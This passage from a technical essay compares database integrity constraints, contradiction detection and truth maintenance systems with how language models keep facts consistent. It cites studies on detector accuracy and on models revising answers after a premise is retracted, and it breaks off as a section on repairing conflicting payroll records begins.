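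Even a perfect translation into standard form would identify only the question, not the fact that answers it. In the Person table, *Where was Marie Curie born?* and *Who was born in Warsaw?* lead to the same cell, so their answers have to agree. But they are still two different standard questions, so a language model makes a separate prediction for each, and nothing ensures that a model that answers "Warsaw" to the first will include Curie in its answer to the second. The fact has a key only when the standard form contains an id and software uses that id to find a row in an external store. Wording still matters if the store is searched by matching text. Ganesh and colleagues found that paraphrasing a question often changed which Wikipedia passages a word-based search returned, and that the model's answers varied most on the questions where this happened. A lookup by id returns the same row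 every time, provided that entity resolution has matched the id to the right person.

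## Forbidding incompatible facts: schema constraints and contradiction detection

Once each person has a single id, a database can check whether the facts recorded under that id are compatible. The designer declares the rules in the schema, and each kind of rule catches a different mistake:

| Constraint | Declaration | What it refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Type | `birth_year integer` | "about 1867" |
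| Domain | `CHECK (birth_year BETWEEN 1 AND 2100)` | 18670, a typing slip |
| Not null | `name text NOT NULL` | a person without a name |
| Comparison within a row | `CHECK (birth_year <= death_year)` | born 1934, died 1867 |
| Functional dependency | `UNIQUE (person_id)`, in a table of births | a second birthplace for Marie Curie |
| Forbidden combination | ¬∃ i, b, y [Born(i, b) ∧ Prize(i, y) ∧ y < b] | a prize dated 1811 for Marie Curie |

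A functional dependency says that rows which agree on one column must agree on another. "One birthplace per person" is the dependency of birthplace on person:

∀ i, p, q [ BornIn(i, p) ∧ BornIn(i, q) → p = q ]

The Person table allows only one birthplace per person, because each id has one row and each row has one cell for the birthplace. If the designer moved birthplaces to a separate table, with a person id and a place id in each row, two rows could give Curie different birthplaces unless the person id were declared UNIQUE.

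The rule about prizes draws on two tables. Most database systems limit a CHECK to one row, so a designer would write this rule as a trigger, a small program that the database runs whenever a table changes. The designer must also be sure that the forbidden combination is impossible. A plausible rule against prizes dated after the winner's death, for example, would wrongly reject the 1931 Nobel Prize in Literature awarded to the Swedish poet Erik Axel Karlfeldt, who had died that April.

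The software normally checks each change as it happens, which is sometimes too early. Suppose a clerk adds a person born in Kraków before adding Kraków to Place. The foreign key would block the new Person row. If the designer declares the rule `DEFERRABLE INITIALLY DEFERRED`, the software checks it at the end of the transaction, a group of changes that take effect together or not at all. The clerk can add the two rows in either order within that transaction. PostgreSQL allows deferral for keys and foreign keys, but always tests CHECK and NOT NULL immediately.

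A row with a null death year passes the date check because the comparison is unknown, and a CHECK rejects a row only if its condition is false. A search with the same condition would leave the row out, because a search returns a row only if the condition is true. The check has to accept nulls so that users can store a living person without inventing a death year. But if someone entered Marie Curie's birth year as 1967 instead of 1867 and left her death year null, the check would not catch the error until someone entered 1934 as the year of her death.

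Declaring rules in the schema matters more now that language models write database code. *When the Application Layer Is Disposable* (2026) describes a small test in which language models wrote SQL for a database with six rules that its schema did not declare. In all 60 trials, the SQL contained no checks, not even for duplicate keys. Putting the rules in the prompt produced more checks, but also much longer and more varied code. For one rule, the average length rose from 16 words to 153, and several statements contained unfilled placeholders that would have silently corrupted the data. The paper concludes that the database should enforce the rules, whoever writes to it.

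### What a missing fact means

The effect of a constraint also depends on how the system treats unrecorded facts. Reiter (1977), in *On Closed World Data Bases*, distinguished two assumptions. Under the open-world assumption, a system accepts only what it can prove from the stored facts and leaves everything else undecided. Under the closed-world assumption, it treats a simple fact as false if it cannot prove it. If a table of marriages is empty, a closed-world system concludes that Marie Curie never married, while an open-world system leaves the question undecided.

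The closed-world assumption works for a train timetable, where a train that is not listed does not run. It works poorly for biographies, which omit many true facts, and it can even create a contradiction. If a system holds only the statement "Pierre Curie was born in Paris or in Warsaw", it can prove neither birthplace, so it assumes both are false, which contradicts the statement.

The same rule can have different effects under the two assumptions. *Bridging the Gap Between OWL and Relational Databases* (Motik, Horrocks and Sattler, 2009) compares databases with OWL, a standard language for describing concepts on the web, which uses the open-world assumption. If every person must have a birthplace, a database that enforces the rule rejects a record without one, while an OWL system accepts it and infers that the person has an unknown birthplace. If a person can have at most one birthplace,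 an OWL system given both Warsaw and Paris for Marie Curie concludes that they are the same place, unless somebody has told it that they are different.

This has misled designers. Motik and colleagues describe BioPAX, a vocabulary for exchanging data between biological databases, which has a rule about the kinds of object that can have names. The rule was meant to catch wrongly typed data, but OWL uses it to infer that anything with a name belongs to one of the permitted kinds. Open-world reasoning is still useful when data is missing. If married people qualify for a tax cut, an OWL system can infer that Peter qualifies from the fact that he is married, even if the data doesn't include his wife's name.

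Ordinary text is closer to the open-world assumption. A biography that never mentions Curie's daughters does not deny that she had any. Comparing statements can reveal a conflict between two of them, but it cannot enforce a constraint like NOT NULL, which requires a value to be present.

### What the database knows

A rule that every person has a birthplace is about the records, but it is not obvious what it means for a database to satisfy it. Two natural definitions fail. Under the first, a database satisfies the rule if the stored facts and the rule can be true together. This definition accepts a row for Marie Curie with no birthplace, since she may have one that nobody recorded, but the rule was meant to exclude such rows. Under the second, the stored facts must logically imply the rule. This definition rejects an empty Person table, which contains no faulty record, because an empty table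 does not imply that everyone has a birthplace.

Reiter's later answer, as Motik and colleagues summarise it, was that integrity constraints are epistemic, meaning that they concern what the database knows. With K for "the database knows that", the rule splits into two:

∀ i [ K Person(i) → ∃ p K BornIn(i, p) ]

∀ i [ K Person(i) → K ∃ p BornIn(i, p) ]

The upper formula requires the database to know where the person was born, as NOT NULL does. The lower one requires it to know only that the person was born somewhere, so it allows a null.

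In *A Knowledge-Level View of Consistent Query Answers*, Evangelista (2004) applies this distinction to conflicting records. Two offices of one company hold different social security numbers for an employee, Jane Smith. Each office's file obeys the rule of one number per person, but the two files together break it. On Evangelista's reading, the combined system knows that she has a number but not which one; deciding which number to drop is a separate problem.

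Motik and colleagues object to treating constraints only as statements about records, because databases also use them to reason about the world. For example, given the rule about dates, software can return an empty list when someone searches for people who died before they were born, without reading any rows.

The epistemic reading is hard to apply to a language model's weights, which have nothing like a null. Testing whether a model knows Curie's birthplace would require a stable difference between knowing and not knowing, but rewording a question can turn a refusal into an answer.

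### Contradictions in text

Software finds a second birthplace in a table by comparing two cells, but in text it has to judge whether "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw" and "Curie, a native of Paris, studied physics" can both be true. Programs do this in two main ways. One is to use an entailment classifier, a fairly small model that takes two sentences and labels them as entailment (the first implies the second), contradiction, or neutral (neither). The other is to give both passages to a general language model and ask whether they conflict.

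"Marie Curie was born in Poland" and "Marie Curie was born in the Russian Empire" are both true, because Warsaw belonged to the Russian Empire in 1867 and is in Poland today. They look contradictory because one person cannot be born in two countries. A database could make the same mistake if its Place table has only one country column, since it can't store both answers. The designer can fix this by giving each country a start and end date, so that the rule allows one country per place at any one time. The designer does this once, in the schema, but a program that compares sentences has to decide for every pair whether both can be true, often without a date in either sentence.

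Human-written rules have similar problems of scope. A strict leave policy for temporary staff and a generous one for professors do not conflict, because nobody is subject to both. *CLASH* (Sami, Tang et al., 2026) therefore counts two rules as contradictory only if both apply to some situation in which no course of action satisfies both.

### Measuring broken rules

A tester who knows how a model's answers should fit together can count how often they fail to. Li, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *A Logic-Driven Framework for Consistency of Neural Models*, defined two rates for rules of the form "if L, then R". The global violation rate, ρ, is the share of all cases that break the rule. The conditional violation rate, τ, counts only the cases where the model believes the condition:

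τ = (cases where the model accepts L but not R) / (cases where the model accepts L)

Suppose the rule is "if a person was born in Warsaw, that person was born in present-day Poland", and a tester asks a model about 1,000 people. The model classifies 40 of them as born in Warsaw, but classifies 10 of those 40 as not born in present-day Poland. Then ρ is 10/1,000, or 1%, and τ is 10/40, or 25%. The other 960 people satisfy the rule trivially because the model did not classify them as born in Warsaw. A model that never classified anyone as born in Warsaw would have a ρ of zero, but its τ would be undefined because the denominator would be zero.

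Li and colleagues applied these measures to entailment classifiers, so their results help show whether such a classifier can act as a checker. Contradiction is symmetric, so if A contradicts B, B contradicts A. They trained BERT on a standard set of sentence pairs, then tested it on new pairs in both orders. ρ was 18.6%, but τ was 60.3%, meaning that when BERT found a contradiction in at least one order, it usually gave a different label in the other. Comparing two cells of a table cannot produce this error, because equality does not depend on order.

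Li and colleagues also tested chains of judgements. An older model judged that "John is on a train to Berlin" implies "John is traveling to Berlin", and that the latter contradicts "John is having lunch in Berlin". But it found no contradiction between the first statement and the third. A BERT classifier that scored about 90% on the standard test made this kind of mistake in about 46% of the triples where the rule applied. When they combined this rule with three others about chains, τ was only about 15%, so the figure depends heavily on which rules are grouped together. They then trained models with a penalty for violations, and violations fell sharply.

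Much newer models still have a version of the problem. In *LGMT*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) rewrote logic puzzles in 20 ways that preserve their logical meaning, such as replacing "all birds can fly" with "anything that cannot fly is not a bird". They tested six leading models on 3,091 pairs of original and rewritten puzzles and found many inconsistencies that ordinary accuracy scores had missed. Adding worked examples with step-by-step reasoning to the prompt helped only partly.

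### How accurate the detectors are

The best recent result comes from a task that supplies the relevant documents. Liu, Halfaker and colleagues (2026), in *ConflictScore*, gave Google's Gemini-3.5-Flash a claim and a set of documents and asked whether each document supported or contradicted the claim. Across 2,293 examples, the model found 90% of the conflicts, and 98% of the conflicts it reported were real. It wrongly reported a conflict in about 2.3% of the cases without one. Liu and colleagues examined 50 of the errors and attributed 28 to wrong labels in the data, so the true error rate is probably lower.

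Their definition of a conflict is broad, however, and includes documents from different years that give different populations for Cleveland, Wisconsin. This breadth is useful for warning readers, but a check on stored facts would have to accept both figures, just as it would have to accept both Poland and the Russian Empire.

Other tests are less favourable. Zahweh, Hasan and Chehab (2026), in *Conflict-Aware Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, tested GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, as a judge of contradictions. Its F1 was 95.0% on simple sentence pairs from the SICK collection, but it found only 67.4% of real contradictions between Wikipedia passages. It found 75.2% of the explicit ones and 53.6% of those that took some reasoning to find. It also wrongly flagged as contradictory 30.7% of the pairs in the FEVER collection where the evidence neither supported nor refuted the claim.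 In documents, it typically missed contradictions between passages that were identical except for one name or number, the kind of error a database catches most easily. The model's answers mentioned the difference but called it unimportant.

Contradictions are also common in sources that people trust. Semnani, Burapacheep and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models*, drew 700 facts at random from English Wikipedia. Their language-model search tool flagged 44, and human reviewers confirmed that 23 of these, or 3.3% of the sample, contradicted something elsewhere in the encyclopedia. The true rate may be higher because the tool can miss cases. In a larger set of confirmed inconsistencies, more than half were numerical, and 42% of those were off by one, often in a year. Such differences are trivial to find in a typed column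 if both records have the same id. On a test set of facts chosen because they looked suspicious, the best automatic system ranked an inconsistent fact above a consistent one only 75.1% of the time, against 50% by chance.

Some models rarely detect contradictions while doing another task. *The Logic Chain Breaking Point* (2026) placed contradictions in chains of rules and tested 16 open-weight models. The instruction-tuned Gemma 3 27B detected none of them, and Mistral Small 3.2 24B scored 0.3%. The paper suggests that these models simply continued the chain.

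### Fifty million pairs

A detector that works well on single pairs can still be useless on a large collection. A set of 10,000 statements contains about 50 million pairs (10,000 × 9,999 / 2). A false-alarm rate of 0.1%, far lower than any of the rates above, would produce about 50,000 false alarms. If 200 pairs really conflicted and the detector found them all, about one alert in 250 would be correct. At Gemini-3.5-Flash's rate of 2.3%, the detector would raise more than a million false alarms. This last figure somewhat overstates the problem, because most random pairs are about unrelated things and are easier to judge than the pairs in the tests.

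A database avoids comparing every pair of rows by using an index. To enforce one birthplace per person, it keeps an index of person ids and looks up the id of each new row. For text, the usual substitute for the index is similarity search. Software turns each statement into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that statements about similar things lie close together. It then compares only statements whose embeddings are close.

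Similarity search can find candidates but cannot pick out the contradictions among them. Banerjee and Usbeck (2026), in *MOLDCAST*, give the example of a stored statement that a town had 1,400 residents in 2010. The sentences "The town had 1,200 residents in 2010" and "In 2010, the town's population was 1,200" agree with each other and contradict the stored statement, but similarity search places all three close together. In their test on real Wikipedia edits, ordinary similarity ranked the contradicting sentence above the agreeing one for only 1.2% of queries.

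Banerjee and Usbeck's method gives each passage a second set of numbers, trained to differ when two passages disagree. It ranked the contradiction first three times as often as the previous best method. They also found a flaw in earlier tests. On three standard benchmarks, their method kept 79 to 95% of its advantage over plain similarity even when its learned part received no information about the individual query. GPT-4 had written many of the contradictions, which made them recognizable by their style. High scores on such benchmarks are therefore weak evidence that a program can compare two statements.

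Sami and colleagues combined several filters, much as record matching combines blocking with a closer comparison. They planted 100 contradictions in a local government's staff policies, a collection of 1,755 clauses, which form about 1.5 million pairs.

| Step | Pairs left |
|---|---|
| All pairs | about 1,500,000 |
| Similarity search | about 31,000 |
| Quick screening by GPT-5 mini | 490 |
| Closer reading by GPT-5.1 | 76 real contradictions, 5 false alarms |

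For the similarity search, a language model first wrote an imaginary clause that would contradict each real one, and the software favoured neighbours that resembled it. In the closer reading, GPT-5.1 received each candidate along with the five clauses before and after it, where policies often state their exceptions. Without those surrounding clauses, it confirmed 81 real contradictions but raised 29 false alarms. An entailment classifier used in place of GPT-5.1 found 62 real contradictions and raised 41 false alarms. The false-alarm counts exclude pairs that matched a planted clause with a clause other than its intended partner. On unaltered policies, the system also found five genuine contradictions that nobody had planted, three at a university and two in the US Defense Department's personnel rules.

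The filters made the job manageable, but the system missed 24 of the 100 planted contradictions. The search and screening lost 8, and GPT-5.1 rejected the other 16, mostly because it classified the two clauses as covering different situations. A uniqueness rule in a database, by contrast, catches every violation. Stronger models than GPT-5.1 now exist and would probably reject fewer contradictions, but they cannot recover a pair that an earlier filter has dropped.

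### Rules on a model's output

A language model can also fill in the database, for example by reading a biography and supplying a birth year. Lee, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Integrity Constraints*, propose that users declare rules for such outputs inside the query. Their paper sets out a design and reports no experiments. For Curie, one line might read:

`ASSERT birth_year GROUNDED AND birth_year BETWEEN 1000 AND 2026 RETRY 2 IGNORE ON FAIL`

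The year must appear in the biography and fall within the range. If the output fails, the system asks the model again, up to twice, and then leaves the row out. `CONTINUE` in place of `IGNORE` would let the faulty value through, and `ABORT` would cancel the whole query. Lee and colleagues describe six types of rule:

| Type | Example for a biography of Curie | How the system checks it |
|---|---|---|
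| Domain | The birth year is a number in a given range | Exactly |
| Inclusion or exclusion | The summary leaves out medical details | Exactly for fixed words, by a model for topics |
| Grounding | The answer comes from the biography | Exactly for extracts, by a model for summaries |
| Soundness | The reasoning behind a yes-or-no decision is valid | By a model |
| Relevance | The extracted date is for her birth, not her daughter's | By a model |
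| Assertion | Any other test, such as whether a web link works | Depends on the test |

Only the exact checks give the same guarantee as an ordinary integrity constraint. A second model used as a checker can miss violations and raise false alarms, so Lee and colleagues want people to label samples of its outputs and measure both kinds of error.

Constrained decoding enforces some rules while the model is still generating its answer. Software removes every token that would break the rule, and the model chooses among the rest. This can restrict the answer to a number, a date format or a value from a list. Suppose that, for Curie's birthplace, a model gives Kraków a probability of 60%, Paris 30% and Warsaw 10%, and that the rule allows only names in the Place table. If Kraków is not in the table, the software removes it and rescales Paris to 75% and Warsaw to 25%. The answer is now certain to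 be a valid entry, but it will probably be wrong, because Curie was born in Warsaw. Lee and colleagues recommend this method only for simple rules, and they also put the rule in the prompt so that the software does not push the model towards answers to which it assigns very low probability.

Database queries can supply many of these rules by themselves. *Play by the Type Rules* (Glenn, Samuel and Liu, 2025) presents a method that infers the required type of a model's output from the surrounding SQL. If a query compares the output with the country column, for example, the output should be a country. The method improved accuracy by 7% on questions that need several steps, and its response time was 53% better than that of comparable systems.

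A gate of this kind can reject a birth year of "unknown", a death date earlier than the birth date, or a quotation that does not appear in the source, but it accepts any well-formed falsehood that agrees with everything already stored. The result also depends on the order in which facts arrive. If the false value "Paris" reaches an empty birthplace table first, a rule of one birthplace per person accepts it and then rejects the correct value, "Warsaw", as a conflict.

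Zahweh and colleagues tested a gate in which their judge held back conflicting passages of text until a user chose between them. They uploaded altered versions of documents and simulated a user who always chose the original. The altered passage reached the answering model for 18% of the affected questions with the gate, down from 85% without it. The share of correct answers rose only from 61.0% to 63.5%, a difference that could be due to chance. Even without the gate, the model had seldom repeated the altered facts.

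The gate also doesn't change the model's weights. A retry adds an error message to the context, and constrained decoding limits one answer. If the software rejects "Paris" and the model then supplies "Warsaw", the table is correct, but the same model may still answer "Paris" in a new conversation without the gate.

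## When a supporting fact is removed: referential integrity and retraction

Removing a fact can break a rule just as adding one can. Suppose somebody deletes Warsaw from the Place table. Marie Curie's row still holds 10 as her birthplace id, but Place no longer has a row with that id. Programmers call this a dangling reference, and data has referential integrity when it contains none.

In logical terms, a foreign key is an inclusion dependency, a rule that every value in one column must also appear in another:

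{birthplace ids in Person, leaving out nulls} ⊆ {ids in Place}

For the two original tables, this is {10, 11} ⊆ {10, 11}, which is true. Deleting Warsaw makes it {10, 11} ⊆ {11}, which is false. The rule can fail when the left side gains a value or the right side loses one, so the software has to check changes to both tables. SQLite, a small database program built into many phones and browsers, blocks inserting a row whose target is missing and deleting a row that others point to. Null references are exempt from the rule.

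### Deleting Warsaw

Refusing the deletion is one of several ways to keep the rule true. Supabase's *Cascade Deletes*, a help page from a database hosting company, lists five policies, and the designer picks one for each foreign key.

| Policy | Effect of deleting Warsaw |
|---|---|
| RESTRICT | The software refuses, and both rows stay |
| NO ACTION | The same, but the check can wait until the end of the transaction |
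| CASCADE | Warsaw goes, and so does Marie Curie's whole row |
| SET NULL | Warsaw goes, and her birthplace id becomes null |
| SET DEFAULT | Warsaw goes, and her birthplace id takes the column's default value |

With a deferred check, NO ACTION lets a clerk delete the Warsaw row and re-enter it under the same id within one transaction, whereas RESTRICT blocks the deletion immediately.

CASCADE loses the most because it deletes her whole row, including her name and dates, which did not depend on the Place table. If a table of prizes refers to Person and also cascades, the records of her two Nobel Prizes are deleted too. The policy suits things that cannot exist without their parent, such as the individual lines of a cancelled order. SET NULL loses only the birthplace, but the null doesn't show whether a birthplace was ever on record. SET NULL also fails if the designer has declared the column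 NOT NULL.

SET DEFAULT can create a false fact. If the default is 11, the row for Paris, deleting Warsaw makes the database record that Marie Curie was born in Paris. DbSchema, which sells database design software, points out that the deletion fails if no parent row has the default value, but row 11 exists here, so the deletion succeeds.

### References and reasons

Referential integrity guarantees that the target of a reference exists, but not that it is the right one, as when the clerk mistakenly entered 11 for Curie's birthplace.

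A foreign key also does not make the row it references a reason to believe the fact. Row 10 of Place is part of what the birthplace record states, and deleting that row gives nobody a reason to doubt that Curie was born in Warsaw. If a historian showed that the document behind her birthplace was a forgery, we would have good reason to doubt it, but row 10 would still exist and no foreign key would be violated. A record of why a system holds a fact is called a justification, and an ordinary schema has no place for one unless the designer adds it.

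References and justifications also combine differently. If a row has a birthplace id and a burial place id, both targets must exist. If a belief has two independent justifications, one is enough. Within a single justification every part is necessary: "Curie was born in present-day Poland" follows from "Curie was born in Warsaw" together with "Warsaw is in present-day Poland", and from neither alone. With r for references and the other letters for premises, the two conditions are:

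row allowed: r₁ ∧ r₂ ∧ …

belief held: (a₁ ∧ a₂ ∧ …) ∨ (b₁ ∧ b₂ ∧ …) ∨ …

### Truth maintenance systems

In 1979 Jon Doyle described a program that tracks justifications and called it a truth maintenance system. *An Assumption-based TMS* (de Kleer, 1986) explains how it works before proposing de Kleer's own version. A problem solver draws conclusions and reports each one, with its premises, to the truth maintenance system. The system gives every statement a node and marks the node "in" if the statement currently has a valid justification and "out" if it has none. A statement marked "out" is only unsupported, and the system would need a justification for its negation to treat it as false.

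Each of Doyle's basic justifications has two lists. Everything on the first must be in, and everything on the second must be out. Suppose that two sources give Curie's birthplace, the university register from the earlier example and the biography by her daughter Ève:

| Justification for "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw" | Must be in | Must be out |
|---|---|---|
| First | The register gives Warsaw | The register is a forgery |
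| Second | The biography gives Warsaw | (nothing) |

If somebody proves the register a forgery, the first justification stops being valid, but the birthplace stays in because the second is still valid. The "must be out" list lets a new fact remove a belief. A foreign key cannot do this, since adding a row to Place never deletes a person.

A designer could try to get the same effect from foreign keys, by storing the birthplace in a row with two references, one to the register and one to the biography, both set to CASCADE. The results differ at the first withdrawal:

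| Step | Cascading deletion | Truth maintenance |
|---|---|---|
| Withdraw the register | Birthplace deleted | Birthplace in, because of the biography |
| Withdraw the biography too | Still absent | Birthplace out |
| Restore the register | Still absent | Birthplace in again |

Cascading deletion removes a belief when it loses one supporting reason, even if others remain. It also erases the row, so somebody must enter the birthplace again when the register is restored. A truth maintenance system keeps the node and its justifications after the node goes "out" (is no longer believed), because later information may make one of those justifications valid.

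A more careful designer would store each reason as a row in a separate table and add a trigger that deletes a birthplace when its last reason is deleted. This passes the test above but fails when beliefs support each other in a circle. For example, "Curie was born in Warsaw" supports "Curie was born in what is now Poland's capital", and vice versa. After both sources are removed, each statement still has the other as a reason, so the trigger deletes neither. Doyle's system prevents this by requiring well-founded support, meaning that a chain of reasons may not lead back to the statement it supports.

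De Kleer changed what the system records. His version labels each statement with the smallest sets of assumptions from which it follows. Let A be the assumption that the register is reliable, B that the biography is, and C that an obituary naming Paris is. The labels are then:

- Born in Warsaw: {A}, {B}
- Born in Paris: {C}

The set {A, B} also implies Warsaw, but the label omits it because {A} is enough. Since nobody has two birthplaces, {A, C} and {B, C} are "nogoods", sets of assumptions that cannot all be true. To determine whether Warsaw follows from someone's current assumptions, the system checks whether they include A or B. Withdrawing the register only changes the set of assumptions that the system checks.

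Doyle's system has to keep its current beliefs consistent, so when Warsaw and Paris conflict, it must give up an assumption. De Kleer's system can keep both birthplaces, each under its own assumptions, and only conclusions that rely on an incompatible combination lose their support. He needed this for programs that find faults in electronic circuits. Such a program assumes that every component works, predicts the measurements, and uses each contradiction to narrow down which component has failed, so it has to follow several incompatible predictions at once. The drawback is that n assumptions can produce up to 2ⁿ combinations. De Kleer recommends his version for tasks that call for many solutions and concedes that it does extra work when one is enough.

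Neither system checks whether a reason is a good one. Both treat statements as symbols without content, so if the problem solver records the register's entry on Warsaw as a justification for "Marie Curie was tall", the system accepts that statement for as long as the entry stands.

### Withdrawing a premise in conversation

People also retract things in conversation. A user may tell a model that the university register is a forgery and then ask again where Curie was born. The model has the text so far, which still contains the withdrawn statement and the model's earlier answer, but it has no list of justifications to consult.

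Park, Lim and Choi (2026), in *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?*, tested how well models handle this. They gave a model some evidence and a question, and let it answer. They then withdrew part of the evidence, without claiming it was false, and repeated the question. In half the cases the remaining evidence still supported the original answer, and in the other half it required a different one. Two earlier tests that also remove premises, ReviseQA and DeltaLogic, have no cases where a conclusion remains justified after losing a supporting premise, so they would not penalize a model that gave up its conclusion whenever a supporting premise was removed.

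Their simplest task is to choose, from three candidates, the one with priority or, if none has priority, the one with the highest score. Suppose A scores 7, B scores 9, C scores 5, and B has priority. The answer is B, and it stays B after the user withdraws "B has priority", because B also has the highest score. In the matching case, B has priority but another candidate has the highest score, so the answer should change after the withdrawal.

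A truth maintenance system would handle this with two justifications for choosing B. The first requires "B has priority" to be in. The second requires "B has the highest score" to be in and "somebody has priority" to be out. Withdrawing B's priority makes the first justification invalid and the second valid in the same step.

The other three tasks adapt existing datasets. bAbI contains short reports of people moving between rooms, FOLIO contains logic problems in everyday English, and ProofWriter contains artificial facts and rules. Park and colleagues tested ten models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, all of them open-weight, meaning that anyone can download them. The table gives average accuracy in per cent. "Reasoning" means the model wrote a brief reason before its second answer.

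| Task | First answer | Should stay | Should stay, with reasoning | Should change | Should change, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a candidate | 100.0 | 46.7 | 74.5 | 93.1 | 91.8 |
| bAbI | 76.1 | 64.5 | 79.8 | 56.4 | 80.1 |
| FOLIO | 63.1 | 30.9 | 53.5 | 81.3 | 80.9 |
| ProofWriter | 52.7 | 28.6 | 41.2 | 42.3 | 58.4 |

On the selection task, the models' accuracy on the original questions rounded to 100.0%. They were nearly always right when the answer had to change, but they gave up more than half of the answers they should have kept. A system that cascades deletions would produce the same imbalance, because it deletes a conclusion whenever any one of the reasons for it is deleted.

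Results varied widely between models, however. Without reasoning, Qwen3-32B kept 97.8% of the answers that should stay, Llama 3.1 8B 91.1% and Gemma 3 27B 89.3%, while Mistral 7B kept 5.4%, OLMo 2 7B 0.4% and OLMo 3 7B 0.2%. Picking one of the three candidates at random would have scored 33%, so the weakest models were avoiding the candidate whose priority the user had withdrawn, rather than getting confused about the scores. Gemma 3 4B made the opposite error once it wrote out its reasoning, keeping 97.5% of the answers that should stay but getting only 43.2% right when the answer should change.

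### Why the answers look like cascading deletion

The written reasons give some idea of what goes wrong. In one case, S had priority and the scores were U 701, X 774 and S 837. After the user withdrew S's priority, Gemma 3 27B correctly restated that the highest score now decides, but then wrote that "X has the highest score at 774". It left S out of the comparison, as if S were no longer a candidate, much as CASCADE removes Marie Curie's whole row when only her birthplace has lost its target. Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B compared all three scores and kept S. Park and colleagues chose this example because many models failed on it, so it doesn't show how common the error is.

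The form of the task probably contributes too. While B has priority, a model can answer without looking at the scores, so nothing in the conversation links B's score to the choice of B. A truth maintenance system keeps its answer only because somebody has already recorded the second justification, but a model has to work it out after the first is withdrawn. When Park and colleagues asked for a brief reason before the answer, the share of answers that Qwen3-14B correctly kept rose from 17.1% to 97.5%. The same request hardly helped Mistral 7B and OLMo 2 7B, which kept only 9.0% and 13.4%.

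Another possible cause is the model's first answer, which remains in the conversation. Park and colleagues blocked attention (the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier text) from the last position of the prompt to that answer. Accuracy on selection answers that should stay rose by 0.9 percentage points on average across nine models. Blocking the original evidence instead lowered it by 12.3 points. The first answer therefore does not seem to be the main problem. The comparison is loose, though, because the blocked and unblocked runs started from separately generated conversations, and accuracy rose for some models and fell for others.

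FOLIO has the same imbalance as the selection task, but for a partly different reason. Whenever an answer in FOLIO should change, the correct new answer is "Unknown". A model that answered "Unknown" after every withdrawal would score 100% on those cases and zero on the others. Some of the answers that should stay the same never depended on the withdrawn premise. In one case, the conclusion was that the last summer Olympics were not in Tokyo, one premise was that they were, and the user withdrew only the statement that the Olympics are a sporting event. Llama 3.1 8B changed its answer from "False" to "Unknown". Cascading deletion would have kept the original answer, since it removes only what refers to the deleted item. The FOLIO figures also rest on only 24 original problems, which Park and colleagues turned into 500 pairs of test cases by renaming things, reordering premises and negating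 conclusions.

ProofWriter comes closest to the example of the register and the biography, because some of its statements have two or three independent sets of reasons. One problem states that the bald eagle is blue, that it is big, and that if it is big then it is blue. After the user withdraws the first statement, the other two still prove that the eagle is blue. All five models shown for this case missed that proof when they wrote out their reasoning, and answered "Unknown" or "False". When the user also withdrew the rule, "Unknown" became correct, but Qwen3-32B wrote that the statement "cannot be derived" and answered "False", treating a statement that was out as if its negation were in. Overall accuracy on ProofWriter is less informative about retraction, because the models got only 52.7% of the original questions right.

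bAbI departs from the pattern. Without reasoning, models did slightly better when the answer should stay (64.5%) than when it should change (56.4%), and with reasoning the two figures were almost equal. The design of the cases probably explains much of this. If Mary moved to the kitchen and then to the garden, she is in the garden. To make a case where the answer should stay, Park and colleagues withdrew her earlier move or somebody else's, so the report behind the answer remained. To make a case where it should change, they withdrew her latest move, and the model had to go back and find the kitchen. Abandoning "garden" is not enough to get that right.

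### Instructions and further training

Telling a model to reconsider helps only a little. Park and colleagues tried several instructions on five of the models, including "Keep the previous answer if it is still supported." Instructions to judge from the remaining evidence raised accuracy by 8.6 points, from 54.9%, on selection answers that should stay the same. General advice to read carefully and answer accurately raised it by 7.0 points. Across the four tasks, the gains averaged 3.2 and 1.4 points respectively, and on FOLIO both kinds of instruction slightly lowered accuracy. Most of the benefit on the selection task may therefore come from simply asking for more care.

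Fine-tuning improves a model much more on the task it was trained on than on other tasks. Park and colleagues fine-tuned the same five models on correct answers after a withdrawal, using LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones fixed. They used 1,000 examples for the selection task and 500 for each of the others.

| Task | Average gain from training on the same task | Average gain from training on the selection task |
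|---|---|---|
| Choosing a candidate | +44.5 | (the same) |
| bAbI | +31.5 | +5.8 |
| FOLIO | +36.1 | +6.0 |
| ProofWriter | +53.2 | +2.0 |

After training on the selection task, all five models kept at least 98.8% of the selection answers that should stay, but little of this carried over to other tasks. On FOLIO, the share of such answers that Llama 3.1 8B kept fell from 16.4% to 5.6%. The models seem mostly to have learned how withdrawals work in one kind of exercise, since a general habit of checking for remaining reasons should have helped more on ProofWriter, where the same habit solves the problem.

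All ten models are small by the standards of late 2026, and the leading models reason at much greater length before answering. Qwen3-32B scored 97.8% on the selection task, which suggests that the leading models would also do well on it. But size alone did not solve the harder tasks. Even with brief reasoning, Qwen3-32B kept only 62.6% of the answers it should have kept in FOLIO and 48.8% in ProofWriter.

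### Keeping the reasons outside the model

Software that stores the premises as separate records can avoid the problem of retraction by deleting the withdrawn premise, writing a new prompt from the remaining ones, and asking the question again in a new conversation. On the selection task, the new prompt would contain the rule and the three scores, but no statement that any candidate has priority. On ProofWriter the gain would be smaller, because the models often reasoned wrongly even before any retraction.

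Asking again takes a lot of computation when a system has stored thousands of conclusions. Recorded justifications help because software can use them to find the conclusions that relied on the withdrawn premise and keep those that have another reason. The mechanism works in full for an external store if the reasons are recorded correctly, and some agent memories now track dependencies this way. In Doyle's design, a program that applied explicit rules supplied each justification. A language model that writes to a store has to generate its own justifications, which may omit a premise it used or a second reason that would have been enough on its own.

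Thousands of training texts may have contributed to a model's answer "Warsaw", but its weights contain no comparable record linking the answer to any of them. If one of those texts turns out to be a forgery, a developer cannot remove it and see whether the answer still stands without retraining the model on the remaining texts. Methods that edit weights change the answer directly, regardless of what supported it.

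## Repairing facts that already conflict

Constraints keep new conflicts out of a database, but a table may hold conflicts already, because somebody merged two sources or added a rule after the data. Suppose that a company combines two payroll files. Each employee should have one salary, but one id now has two rows:

| id | salary |
|---|---|
| 783626 | 80,000 |
| 783626 | 65,000 |

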